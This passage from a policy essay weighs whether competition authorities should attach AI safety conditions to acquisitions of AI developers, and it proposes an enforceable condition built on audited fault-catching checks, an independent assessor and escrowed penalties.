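Opponents answer that competition authorities have neither the expertise nor the legal power to judge a buyer's safety record. Their staff are mostly lawyers and economists, and their legal task is to decide whether a merger harms competition. The European Commission took this position on privacy in 2014, when it treated concerns about Facebook holding more personal data as a matter for data protection law. The CMA looked only at competition when it cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team. An authority that blocked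 a deal over the buyer's safety record would probably lose in court.

The argument about expertise is the weaker of the two. The CMA relies on Ofcom to help monitor Vodafone and Three, and could ask the UK's AI Security Institute for similar help. The lack of a legal mandate is a real obstacle, but legislators can remove it. British ministers can already intervene in mergers on a few public-interest grounds. They added financial stability to the list in 2008 and the ability to respond to public health emergencies in 2020.

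Governments can also stop a deal on national security grounds, not just competition grounds. Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires buyers to notify the government of many acquisitions of AI companies, and ministers can block them or attach conditions. In the United States, a government committee reviews foreign purchases for national security risks. These powers could apply to a developer whose models might help someone build weapons, but they would not cover most ordinary safety promises.

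A more serious objection is that merger conditions would bind only companies that merge. If testing for biological weapons is worth requiring of a newly acquired laboratory, it is equally worth requiring of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stricter merger rules would also give buyers another reason to choose licence-and-hire deals, which authorities may not learn of until they are complete. And a government that could block a deal on safety grounds might use that power to punish a company it disliked.

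The case for a general safety law is therefore stronger for basic standards. But such a law does not settle what should happen to promises that go beyond it. Even under California's law, a buyer can weaken those promises as long as it publishes the change. Safety law could reasonably set the minimum for everyone, while merger conditions cover only the commitments that the sale itself puts at risk. The disagreement is partly about how much of the danger comes from the sale, and the evidence on cause and effect is inconclusive.

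### A condition that could work

The cases suggest how to write a condition that someone could enforce. Suppose a buyer is acquiring a developer whose reviewers check each model before release. Before closing, an outside assessor plants 50 faults in the models and test records, and the reviewers catch 40 of them. The parties could then agree on these terms:

| Part of the condition | Proposed term |
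|---|---|
| Measure | The developer completes every test in its current safety framework before each major release, and catches at least 34 of 50 planted faults in a check every six months |
| Baseline | The 40 faults, or 80%, that reviewers caught before closing |
| Term | Five years, with a public review a year before the end |
| Monitor | An assessor that the buyer cannot dismiss, paid from money set aside at closing, who publishes the results |
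| Penalty | No release until the tests are complete, and $300 million if the developer fails a check and an immediate repeat |

The pass mark is below the baseline because luck affects the result. Reviewers who still catch 80% of faults on average would find fewer than 34 out of 50 about 1.4% of the time. Over ten checks in five years, they would have roughly a 13% chance of failing at least one. Requiring a second failure makes an undeserved penalty very unlikely. If the buyer's cuts lowered the true rate to 60%, the reviewers would fail a single check about 84% of the time and both checks about 71% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewers catch or miss each fault independently and that the faults stay equally hard to catch.

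To deter a buyer from breaking a promise, the penalty must exceed the buyer's gain divided by the chance of detection. If weaker checks are worth $200 million to the buyer every six months, and the buyer has a 71% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $200 million divided by 0.71, or about $281 million. The authority that fined Facebook did not base the penalty on what the company gained. The parties could put the penalty money into an account at closing, so nobody would have to sue a reluctant buyer to collect it.

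The condition should name someone outside the buyer's control who can enforce all of it, such as a state attorney general or a nonprofit with money for lawyers. Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case because they had powers without the right to sue. The buyer should not be able to change who qualifies as the assessor. The condition should also apply to any team that takes over the developer's technology, because Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain left it unclear what the older promises covered.

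The seller could put such a condition in the merger agreement without waiting for new legislation. The seller would probably have to accept a lower price, because the buyer would give up some control and risk $300 million at each check. DeepMind's founders may also have accepted a lower price in 2014, but they got a safety board that nobody could compel Google to convene.
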